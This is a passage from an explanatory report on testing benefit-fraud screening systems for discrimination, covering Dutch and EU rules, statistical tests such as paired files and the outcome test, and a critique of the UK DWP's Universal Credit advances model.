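They also simulated honest searches. They repeatedly drew 100 models from a pool of 10,000 of the same kind, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On a dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000, this reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. For one type of model, performance also improved. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction. The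 model they chose there had the smallest gap on the new data in only about 1% of trials, the same rate as picking one of the 100 at random.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish a firm for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory. A rule should instead require the agency to set aside some data that it doesn't use to choose the model, and to record the comparison it made.

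Finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but a developer with full information about the population can efficiently find one that comes close. A fraud office lacks that information because it knows the outcomes only of cases it investigated. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test that works with such limited data to determine whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type. In fraud screening, better evidence may help more than either kind of comparison, as when an office replaces language skill with wage records.

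### Instructing a language model that reads free text

A language model has no list of features that a rule could restrict, so the most reliable safeguard is to withhold information from it. Software can delete the applicant's name, nationality, birthplace and postcode before the model receives the file, but their writing may still reveal a dialect or first language.

The office can deal with this by having one model copy dates, amounts and account numbers into a fixed form, and a separate program compare the entries without access to the original text. The model may still misread poor Dutch more often than good Dutch, so the office should ask the applicant about an unclear entry instead of flagging it.

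The instructions should name the forbidden inferences, because a general request to be fair leaves too much open. For checking wages, they might read:

> Compare the wages declared on the form with the payslips. Report a mismatch only if the amounts differ for the same month and type of pay. Do not infer the applicant's nationality, ethnicity, religion or first language. Do not treat a name, address, spelling, dialect or use of a translated form as a sign of dishonesty. For each mismatch, give both amounts, the month and the page numbers. If a page is missing or unreadable, write "cannot tell". Do not recommend a decision.

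Software can then check that both amounts appear on the cited pages and discard the mismatch if they don't. This ties each flag to evidence in the file, but it doesn't guarantee equal scrutiny. Suppose the model detects nine out of ten real mismatches in files with foreign names and five out of ten in other files. Even if every flag were correct, people with foreign names whose files contain a mismatch would be almost twice as likely to be flagged. Requiring the model to make the same comparisons in every file and record each result makes such a difference less likely and easier to detect.

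The evidence that instructions work is mixed. Instructions against bias greatly reduced it in Tamkin and colleagues' tests but failed in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic ones. Neither team tested fraud screening, and current models may behave differently. A model's own explanation is poor evidence that it complied. If an operator can remove information that the model should ignore, it should therefore do so rather than rely on an instruction.

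### An example rule for postcode

College voor de Rechten van de Mens uses postcode in a fraud model as its example of a neutral feature that probably affects ethnic groups unequally. It advises organisations to leave a feature out if the statistics are too uncertain to show whether it affects groups unequally. Dutch experts disagree about whether an agency could ever justify an unequal effect. According to Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, most members of a working group on profiling standards thought this was possible in theory, while Amnesty International and two other organisations said no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling.

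The following rule, for an invented benefit office, therefore keeps postcode out of the risk score. Another office might reasonably choose different numbers.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To pay the correct local housing rate and to find claims that give a false address. |
| Permitted use | Staff and software may use the postcode to set the housing rate, send letters and check whether an applicant's own documents give the same address. A mismatch may lead to a request for one document. |
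| Limit | No risk score may use the postcode or any statistic about the area, such as its average income or past fraud rate. Nobody may refuse, reduce or delay a payment, or order a home visit, because of where an applicant lives. |
| Exception | If at least ten apparently unrelated claims from one postcode share a bank account or a forged document, the office may ask everyone who applied from that postcode in the past three months for one proof of address. It must first record why checking only the linked claims is not enough and how the requests would affect ethnic groups, and a lawyer must approve them. Payments continue meanwhile, and the exception ends after 60 days. |
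| Owner | The head of benefits, named in the rule, who approves each exception and reviews the rule every year and whenever the model changes. Developers and investigators cannot grant exceptions. |

The ban on area statistics stops developers from replacing the postcode with the neighbourhood's average income, which would produce much the same score. The exception requires evidence that links particular claims, so the office cannot use it just because past investigations found more abuse in that postcode. Even then, most people who receive a request will be honest, so the office keeps paying them while they look for a lease or an electricity bill.

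## Testing whether a screening system obeys the rule

One part of the example rule on postcode is easy to test. The office takes 1,000 real files, gives each applicant a postcode from another part of the city, recalculates everything that depends on it, and scores the files again. Every score should stay the same, so any change reveals a breach. The cause might be the housing rate. The office may set that rate by postcode, but the developers should then have kept it out of the score.

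A system can pass this test and still treat groups differently, because other features may carry the same information. The office needs to know who belongs to each group before it can compare the groups.

### Finding out who belongs to a group

Most agencies know an applicant's sex and age, and benefit offices usually know nationality. Few record ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and the GDPR prohibits using such data unless an exception applies. According to Weerts, it can take years to establish whether an organisation may use even the personal data it already holds to test for discrimination.

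Explicit consent is one exception, so an agency can run a survey. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the office that asks also decides the claim, so an independent researcher should ask, preferably after the decision. The results may still mislead if flagged applicants respond less often than others. Suppose the system flags 120 of 2,000 minority applicants, or 6%. If 40% of the unflagged applicants respond but only 20% of the flagged ones do, the flag rate among respondents is 3.1%.

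An agency can avoid this problem by sending its flags to the national statistics office, which matches them with population records and returns only totals for each group. The Dutch statistics office supplied data this way for the investigation of DUO. Its records cover migration background but not religion or sexual orientation. Researchers at CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, have also built a tool called the Selectiviteitsscan, which lets an agency test an algorithm through a third party without seeing the sensitive data.

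Linked data can still describe the wrong group of people. In their draft bill *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the Dutch members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann report that 86% of the students who formally objected to DUO's findings in 2014 had a non-European migration background, compared with 22% of those entitled to the grant. They infer that DUO checked students with this background far more often. It probably did, but the students who objected are not a representative sample of those who were checked, so the figures cannot show how much more often.

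If an agency has neither a survey nor linked records, it can infer ethnicity from names and addresses. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the method correctly labels 1,600 of them but also labels 800 other people as members. The table shows what the agency would find in two situations. In the first, the labelling errors are unrelated to who gets flagged. In the second, the system penalises the same districts that the method uses to identify the minority, so everyone labelled as a member has a 7% chance of being flagged.

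| | Actual | Errors unrelated to flags | Errors and flags both depend on district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority flag rate | 6.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Flag rate of others | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Inferring people's origin can hide part of a gap between groups or exaggerate it. An agency should check the method on people whose origin it knows, as researchers studying IRS audits did with North Carolina's voter rolls.

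### The EU's 2026 change on sensitive data

The AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to look for bias, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A benefit office that bought its model could not rely on this permission. Neither could a bank with a fraud detector, because the Act doesn't class fraud detectors as high-risk. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of all other AI systems.

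The processing must be strictly necessary to find and correct biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date measures such as pseudonymisation.
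- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The European Commission had proposed a weaker test that only required the processing to be "necessary", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. European data protection authorities supported the proposal's aim but warned that it must not lower the protection of personal data, the legal news site Mondaq reports. The digital rights network EDRi argues in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law still weakens or complicates the safeguards.

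The concern that someone could steal or misuse a list of applicants' ethnicity is reasonable, but the conditions on access and deletion address it directly. A bigger weakness is that the extended permission creates no duty to test, so an agency that would rather not know about a bias can choose not to collect the data. The ban on access by other parties also seems to make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor, which is another reason to send flags to a statistics office instead.

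The permission covers only AI systems, so it would not have helped anyone test DUO's fixed rules. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann want a separate legal basis for testing such rules. They report that Dutch ministries had identified 357 algorithms by August 2025, of which only 13 were high-risk AI systems and another 247 had a substantial impact on citizens.

### A Dutch standard for comparing groups

In mid-2026 the Dutch standards institute NEN published NTA 8047, a technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms for indirect discrimination. According to the government's announcement, *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (Digital Government, 2026), the working group developed it for systems outside the AI Act, such as fixed rules for selecting files. Government organisations can use it for free but are not required to. The interior ministry plans pilots to find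 out which organisations should start using it.

The research organisation TNO, which helped to write the agreement, describes it as a 65-page document that an agency can work through much like a checklist. One of its minimum requirements is demographic parity, which means each group has the same flag rate. If 10% of the population has a migration background, about 10% of the people selected should have one too. A significant deviation is a warning sign, and the agency must then justify it or change its approach. Meeting the agreement's requirements doesn't guarantee that a system is free of discrimination.

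Comparing flag rates across groups is useful for detecting unfairness because an agency can do it without knowing who was honest. But the comparison can miss a problem. If a group makes up 10% of applicants but only 5% of abusers, and still receives 10% of the flags, its flag rate matches everyone else's even though its members are less likely to commit abuse.

A test of whom the office selects should compare a group's share of flags with its share of applicants, rather than its share of the city's population. Suppose people with a migration background make up 10% of a city but 25% of its benefit applicants. If they receive 25% of the flags, that is two and a half times their share of the city but equal to their share of applicants.

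An agency may try to explain a gap in flag rates between groups by comparing only people who are alike in some other way, such as where they live. Suppose a system flags 6% of applicants in postcode X and 2% in postcode Y, whatever their origin. If 80% of minority applicants and 20% of other applicants live in X, the system flags 5.2% of minority applicants and 2.8% of the others. The gap disappears within each postcode, but this doesn't show that the system obeys the rule, because treating the postcodes differently caused the gap. The agency would have to justify using postcode before relying on the comparison.

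### The same gap can look large or trivial

Suppose a system flags 3% of citizens and 4% of foreigners, so it lets through 97% of citizens and 96% of foreigners. An agency could truthfully report that foreigners are 1.33 times as likely as citizens to be flagged, or that they are 0.99 times as likely to be let through.

Whether a system meets a fixed threshold can depend on whether we compare the shares of people flagged or the shares let through. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment guidelines, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Here the share of foreigners let through is 99% of the share of citizens let through, so the system passes. But the lower flag rate is 75% of the higher one, so the system fails if we compare flag rates. Weerts points out that the rule has no legal standing in the Netherlands and cannot settle a discrimination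 case by itself even in the United States.

When flags are rare, comparing the shares of each group let through nearly always gives a reassuring ratio. If a system flagged 9% of foreigners and 3% of citizens, the ratio would be 0.94, even though foreigners were flagged three times as often. College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) advises organisations to describe the disadvantage in simple language before they choose a measure. In fraud screening the disadvantage is being flagged, so the agency should compare flag rates and report the number of people affected. In this example, that is 600 additional flags for every 10,000 foreign applicants.

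### How many cases a comparison needs

A gap between 3% and 4% could also be chance. For flag rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The figure 7.85 is based on the same 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection as the earlier table on audit samples. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann describe these levels as the accepted norm even for high-risk uses. For rates of 3% and 4%, the formula gives about 5,300 cases per group.

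Many agencies don't have that many applicants. Suppose an office receives 20,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 come from a minority. The large comparison group reduces the number of minority applicants needed, but the office would still need about 3,100, which would take about three years to collect. With one year's data, it could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 3% versus 5%.

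A system can treat women and migrants acceptably on average while flagging migrant mothers far too often, so combinations of traits matter too, but they make the groups even smaller. If the office divides its 20,000 applicants by sex, three age bands, five origins and whether they have children, it gets 60 groups with an average of 333 people. Comparing each group with everyone else would produce about three false alarms even if the system treated every group alike. A stricter significance level can prevent most of these false alarms, but it more than doubles the number of cases needed.

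The office should therefore choose a few combinations in advance, based on what is known about similar systems, and report how uncertain each result is. If the system flags 12 of 300 people in a group, the flag rate is 4%, but the data are compatible with a true rate from about 2.3% to 6.9%. If the rate for other applicants is 3%, writing "no significant difference" would suggest that the office had found equal rates, even though the group's true rate could be more than double that of other applicants.

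Large datasets cause the opposite problem. With enough cases, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant, although it may matter little.

### Why the numbers alone do not settle the question

In January 2026, Weerts concluded that quantitative fairness measures alone cannot demonstrate or prevent discrimination. A measure can show the size of a gap, but someone still has to decide whether the outcome is a disadvantage, which people are in a comparable situation, and whether the agency has a good enough reason for the difference.

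Two offices could both flag 3% of citizens and 4% of foreigners. The gap at one office may exist because it uses postcode, which adds nothing to detection, while the other office compares declared wages with payslips and finds more real mismatches among foreigners. Only the first office's gap would be clearly unjustified.

Equal flag rates don't prove that a system obeys the rule either. Weerts notes that a higher average risk score for one group can count as unequal treatment even if its members stay below the threshold for being flagged, so an agency should compare scores too.

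All 14 Dutch data professionals Weerts interviewed said they looked at how often people in each group were selected and, where possible, how often they were wrongly selected. Several thought developers should not have to decide alone whether a gap between groups was acceptable. Tim Peute, a policy adviser at the institute that commissioned the study, thinks regulators should look at the broader context as well as the assessment of bias, according to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university newspaper Cursor.

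### The outcome test and its blind spot

The outcome test compares hit rates between groups. If 10% of flagged foreigners and 30% of flagged citizens are found to have committed abuse, the system may be flagging foreigners on weaker evidence. The test is popular because an agency needs results only for cases it has already investigated.

A tester should check how each report defines "hit rate" before comparing them. Weerts found that some professionals use the term for the share of flags that are correct, while computer scientists normally use it for the share of all abuse that the system catches. In the invented system described at the start, these figures were 16.8% and 60%.

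The outcome test also has a flaw called infra-marginality. A hit rate is an average over everyone flagged, including people far above the threshold, but fairness depends on how the system treats people close to it. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, each applicant has a 2%, 12% or 40% risk of abuse, and the system flags everyone above 10%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
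| Applicants with 2% risk | 800 | 800 |
| Applicants with 12% risk | 150 | 50 |
| Applicants with 40% risk | 50 | 150 |
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Abusive among those flagged | 38 | 66 |
| Hit rate | 19% | 33% |

The outcome test would suggest that the system is harsher on the first group, although it applies the same threshold to both. The second group has a higher hit rate only because more of its flagged members are far above the threshold.

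The outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose an official distrusts the second group and flags another 165 of its members, each with a risk of only 2%. The system now flags 365 people in that group, of whom about 69 are abusive, so the hit rate falls to 19%. This matches the hit rate in the first group, so the test does not detect the discrimination.

A better test compares cases just above the threshold. In the original example, people just above it have a 12% risk in both groups, which indicates an equal standard. After the official's intervention, the least risky people flagged in the second group have a 2% risk, compared with 12% in the first. But far fewer cases fall near the threshold, and an agency would need about 880 of them in each group to distinguish a hit rate of 12% from one of 8%.

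Both versions of the test depend on what investigators find. If investigators are quicker to see abuse in foreigners' files, the hit rate for foreigners rises and the system looks fairer to foreigners than it is. Equal hit rates are therefore weak evidence of fairness, while a difference is a reason to examine both the scores and the investigations.

### Searching for proxies

An agency can measure how much its features reveal about a protected trait by training a model to predict the trait from them. A common measure of the model's success is how often it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

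In the DUO data, type of education alone partly predicts migration background. According to Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, 63.3% of the 16,023 students at the two lowest levels of vocational education in 2014 had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% of the 104,814 university students. If we drew one student with such a background and one without from these two groups combined, type of education would correctly identify which was which about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The agency should also test all its features together, because several weak proxies can combine into a strong one.

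If the features predict the trait well, the system could use them to distinguish the group, but it may not. To find out whether it does, the agency can try to predict the trait from the risk score alone. If this works no better than guessing, the system doesn't generally rank members of the group higher than other people.

The next step is to remove a feature, retrain the model and measure what changes. In the following example, an office uses a random audit sample to estimate what 1,000 checks would find. The minority makes up 20% of applicants.

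| Features used | Abusive applications found | Minority share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | 42% |
| Without postcode | 158 | 40% |
| Without average local income | 159 | 41% |
| Without either | 151 | 27% |

The disparity falls sharply only when the office removes both features, because each can replace the other. Removing one at a time makes it seem that neither causes much of the disparity, so an agency should remove related features as a group. The office would have to decide whether finding nine more abusive applications justifies checking 150 more people from the minority. Since the versions select many of the same people, it should look closely at the applicants whom only some versions select.

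The office could instead keep the trained model and shuffle a feature's values among applicants. This measures how much the current model relies on the feature, while retraining without it shows what the office would lose by dropping it.

### Paired files for language models

A language model has no list of features to remove, so a tester can instead submit two versions of the same file that differ only in the applicant's name, dialect or address. Weerts found that Dutch public bodies hardly ever use this general kind of test, which measures how a result would change if the person belonged to another group. Her study excluded generative AI, so agencies that use language models have to look elsewhere for guidance.

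Suppose a tester takes 1,000 files that investigators have confirmed as honest and makes two versions of each, one with a Dutch name and one with a Turkish name. The model flags both versions of 20 files, only the Turkish version of 40 and only the Dutch version of 15. The false positive rates are therefore 6% for Turkish names and 3.5% for Dutch ones. If names made no difference, the 55 files with only one version flagged should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tests.

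Pairs also require fewer cases, because the two files in each pair are otherwise identical. If the model flagged only the foreign version in 1.5% of pairs and only the Dutch version in 0.5%, about 1,600 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting the same one-point gap between separate groups, such as flag rates of 3% and 4%, takes about 5,300 people in each group.

The tester has to change the name on every payslip, lease and bank statement, or the model will correctly flag a mismatch. Using many names makes it less likely that the result reflects a reaction to one of them, and the names should suggest people of similar age and social class. For a dialect test, someone who knows the dialect should check that both versions contain the same facts. The tester should also submit some files twice unchanged, since a language model may give different answers to the same file.

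Even a perfectly matched pair doesn't capture all the ways real files differ. A recent immigrant may have payslips in Polish, a short rental history and a surname that two offices spell differently. Changing the name to Jansen doesn't remove those differences. The model could treat the two versions identically and still flag immigrants far more often because it misreads Polish payslips. Pairs can also miss a bias that appears only when features are combined, such as flagging foreign names only in poor districts, unless the tester varies both features.

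An operator should therefore also compare real groups and measure how accurately the model reads each group's documents. If one model copies amounts into a form for a separate program to compare, the operator can check a sample of those amounts by hand. An error rate of 1% in files written in good Dutch and 5% in files written in poor Dutch would be a problem that a test based on changing names would miss.

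### Testing again after launch

Test results go out of date because fraudsters adapt, the mix of applicants changes, and suppliers update their models. A change in the law can also make old labels wrong, because conduct that once broke the rules may now be allowed. Smart Check's bias reversed between the city's tests and the live pilot, so even recent results may not hold for the system in use.

The postcode test and the paired files don't need new applicants, so an office can rerun them whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or the threshold. It should keep some pairs secret from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the system until it passes those particular files.

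Comparisons between groups take longer. In the office with 1,000 minority applicants a year, about 83 apply each month, and a flag rate of 4% means three or four flags. The office can learn almost nothing from one more or one fewer. An agency that tests each month's data separately at the 5% level also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong. It could look at the figures every month for sudden changes but schedule a formal comparison only when it expects to have enough cases.

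The EU's conditions for using sensitive data complicate repeated testing, because an organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It can keep anonymous totals for each group to compare with later results, but it will need a new survey or data linkage for the next test.

The later tests should cover every step at which someone can single out an applicant, including choices by staff. Weerts cites an investigation of DUO's checks that found that staff manually selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or other European origin. A test of DUO's scoring rules alone would not have measured that disparity.

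## Human review, appeals and the decision to keep or stop a system

Operators who keep a flawed system in use often point out that a human makes the final decision in each case. DWP, the British benefits department, relies on this argument for its model for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that cover a new claimant's bills until the first regular payment.

### What the advances model has saved

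Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from DWP's most senior official to MPs, says that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years. Staff rejected about 7,000 requests that it had rated high-risk. In 2024–25 alone, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, so there was roughly one rejection for every 600 advances paid. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost when journalists asked, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

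DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve fraud in advances. But in his letter, Schofield attributes a much larger share of the prevention to the department's controls as a whole, and admits that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. The department estimates the loss in 2024–25 at between nothing and £60 million, a range too wide to show what any single control achieved. The £5 million figure could also understate the model's value, since it leaves out anyone deterred by the prospect of a check.

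Staff confirm fraud 2.9 times as often in the model's referrals as in a random sample. DWP gives only this ratio, not the percentage of referrals confirmed as fraud, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. A loss of £60 million would be 7.5% of the money advanced. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, staff would confirm fraud in about 22% of referrals, and 2,300 rejections a year would imply about 8,000 referrals of honest people. If fraud were less common, more honest people would be referred. The estimate indicates only the scale, because it treats shares of money as shares of requests and counts errors as fraud.

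### Whom the model refers

DWP used requests from April 2024 to March 2025 to compare groups of applicants. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group. The last column is the product of the other two and shows the relative number of rejections per request scored.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Rejected once referred | Rejected per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
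| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

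The age disparity starts at 45, not at 35 as Trendall says, because people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group. The model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as that group, yet staff were 42% less likely to reject them once referred. Under the outcome test, this suggests that the model refers older people on weaker evidence. The figure for people over 65 is less reliable because they made up only 0.1% of the data.

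Referrals of non-UK nationals were right about as often as referrals of UK nationals, so the outcome test gives no sign that the evidence against them was weaker. The burden is still unequal, because a non-UK national who applies is about 2.3 times as likely as a UK national to be honest and have to wait for a check. Equal rejection rates also don't prove equal rates of fraud among the people referred, since reviewers may be quicker to doubt foreign documents. DWP says nationality is not a protected characteristic, which is hard to reconcile with the Equality Act's definition of race.

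DWP calls a result good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. Couples pass this test because both their ratios are below 1, although their referrals were only a quarter as likely to be right as those of single claimants. A fourfold difference deserves an explanation, even though a group with less fraud will often have a lower hit rate under a single threshold.

### The department's defence

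In July 2025, DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and concluded that keeping the model was reasonable. It argued that a human always decides, that a refused applicant can apply again, and that the check does not delay the main Universal Credit claim. The model also finds more fraud per check than random selection, and fraudsters who imitate a group can raise that group's referral rate.

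The burden seems small for most people, but the median delay of one day covers only approved requests, and up to half of those applicants could have waited longer. The figure excludes honest people whom staff wrongly refused. DWP has reduced the burden elsewhere without giving up a model. It used to pause Universal Credit claims while staff checked flagged cases, but stopped after complaints from claimants and elected representatives, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

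The defence is weakest on the traits DWP could not test. Its equality questions are optional, and it uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group respond. Too few of the referred applicants did, so age was the only protected trait DWP tested, and it has no results for ethnicity, sex or disability. The threshold is a sensible precaution against misleading data, but the lack of results is not evidence that the system treats these groups fairly. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning to MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That probably goes too far, because the department could try linking its referrals to other government records. The MPs concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

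DWP plans to retrain the model and repeat the analysis to see whether the gaps by age and nationality shrink. In April 2026, details of the retraining were not yet available. DWP had known about such gaps since at least February 2024, when an internal analysis found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In that analysis, DWP promised quarterly assessments, each with a decision on whether to keep the model.

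Retraining may not solve the problem, because the new version will also learn any unfair suspicion in reviewers' past decisions. DWP says in its public record that it retrains the model when performance falls significantly or an assessment finds disparities, but it names no result that would make it switch the model off.

### A live test on existing claims

DWP is testing a model that helps choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These targeted case reviews check whether a claim is correct. Staff and contractors reviewed over a million claims between 2022 and March 2025, with expected savings of more than £1 billion, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The expected saving is about £1,000 per review, so even a small improvement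 in selection could be worth far more than the advances model. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson expect the scheme to reach millions of people (*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026).

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected trait. The minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The answer may be literally correct, since an employee handles the case after the model selects it and before any investigation. But a claimant the model selects for review still has to produce documents.

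A review can be much harder on a claimant than a day's delay. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose claim DWP has reviewed three times since August 2024, although her doctor had warned that she was a suicide risk. DWP is supposed to leave six months between reviews, but twice began a new one sooner. A complaints body found that DWP had failed to act on her requests to speak to its welfare team, and DWP then promised to stop the reviews. The harm would be the same whether a model or an employee had selected her, so a system that selects claims needs a limit on how often it can select the same person.

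### Do reviewers correct the model or follow it?

People may accept a computer's recommendations too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) warns that fraud examiners may rely too much on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know. He regards this as a predictable result of working under pressure and says agencies should plan for it. His warning is informed, but he does not measure how often this happens.

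DWP sensibly hides the score from reviewers, but they may still come to expect fraud if most of the cases in their queue are high-risk. Computer Weekly found no discussion of automation bias in the 2024 analysis, and DWP did not respond when asked about it.

The age figures suggest that reviewers correct the model to some extent. They approved older applicants much more often than younger ones, whereas the rejection rate would be the same at every age if they rejected everyone who reached them. This does not show that the rejections were right, or that reviewers treat foreign applicants fairly.

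An agency can test its reviewers with files whose correct outcome it knows. It could give them 2,000 honest files and mark a random half as high-risk. If reviewers reject 4% of the unmarked files and 7% of the marked ones, the label causes three extra wrongful refusals per 100 honest applicants marked high-risk. DWP's reviewers see no label, so DWP should instead vary the share of fraudulent cases in the queue.

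Even when a reviewer corrects every mistake, applicants have already had to wait. Human review also does not change whom the model selects, which is one reason Amnesty International considers it an insufficient safeguard.

### What notice, reasons and an appeal need to contain

A minister told Parliament in January 2025 that DWP's Personal Information Charter explains its use of machine learning to claimants (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025)). This general notice does not tell claimants when a model has selected their request. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found more generally that people often don't know when AI affects them.

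If DWP refuses someone an advance, they can appeal in the usual way, but there is no separate process for challenging the model. An honest applicant who waits and then gets the money has no refusal to appeal. On the rough estimate above, thousands of people a year are in this position.

CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023), a study by a British anti-poverty charity, argues that claimants need to know both the rules and how DWP applied them. A notice should therefore arrive before the decision and name the fact in doubt, so that the applicant can correct it. For example:

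> We have not yet paid your advance because your form gives your rent as £650 a month and your tenancy agreement gives it as £560. Please send a recent rent statement or call us by 14 March to explain the difference. Software selected your request for this check, and an employee will make the decision. If you need money for food or heating before then, call this number today.

If the office refuses the request, it should state the fact it found, the evidence for it and the rule it applied. Telling applicants only that their application was high-risk gives them nothing to answer. Someone other than the original reviewer should hear the appeal, with access to the whole file and the power to pay at once. That person should be able to ask why the system selected the case. If the appeal succeeds, the office should correct the case's label in the training data.

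To guard against automation bias, DWP doesn't tell reviewers when a model sent them a case, so they cannot tell the applicant. Software could add this information to the applicant's letter after the reviewer has written the rest.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

DWP officials told MPs that publishing too much about the models could help fraudsters (The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*). DWP withheld information from 17 fields of its public record on these grounds, but it has applied the argument too broadly. It blacked out which age groups and nationalities the model affected in the released version of the 2024 analysis, which officials said was to stop people gaming the system, but the following year it published comparisons by age and nationality.

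The number of referrals and the hit rate would also be of little use to a fraudster, but would show how many honest people the model delays. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can challenge a refusal under freedom of information law, but have no similar way to challenge a department that leaves a field of this record blank.

An independent body can examine details that would be risky to publish. In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain after Brexit, reported that DWP had let it see classified information about the model. The IMA was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). This finding is useful because nobody could establish it from the public record.

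But the IMA concluded that the EU citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage. That is hard to reconcile with a referral rate 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals, unless EU citizens fare better than other foreigners or the IMA does not count a delay as a disadvantage. An inspector should therefore publish the question it asked, the method it used and the error rates it found, even if the features stay secret.

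### A ban or a conditional halt

Amnesty International wants governments to prohibit risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, where a mistake can lead to detention, deportation or severe debt. Its definition of risk profiling covers any estimate of how likely a person or group is to break a rule. It objects that profiling singles people out because they resemble past offenders, not because of anything they have done. It also argues that better data cannot make a profile neutral, since the authority's priorities determine what the model predicts. The tax audits described earlier support this point, because changing what the model predicted reversed the racial gap.

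Amnesty also finds remarkably little published evidence that profiling works, and it distinguishes accurate prediction from effective policy. The advances model, for example, beats random selection by a factor of three but has saved little money. The lack of evidence is a good reason to demand it from every operator, but a weaker reason for a ban, which would also stop a system whose operator could provide the evidence and which leads only to a request for one document.

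The Dutch Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme is more open to such a system. In May 2026 it called on the government to end its current data-driven profiling and limit new uses. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) describes this as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. If the government continues anyway, the commission wants it to show in advance that a profile has no discriminatory effects, and to keep monitoring it. The commission is particularly concerned that several agencies profile the same people. No agency would find this combined burden by testing only its own system. The commission accepts that a halt would significantly affect government agencies.

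Defenders of profiling argue that officials discriminate without it too. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, and DUO's staff chose students with a non-European background for home visits far more often than other students. This is a good argument against returning to officials' hunches, but not against the commission's proposal to check people at random or check everyone.

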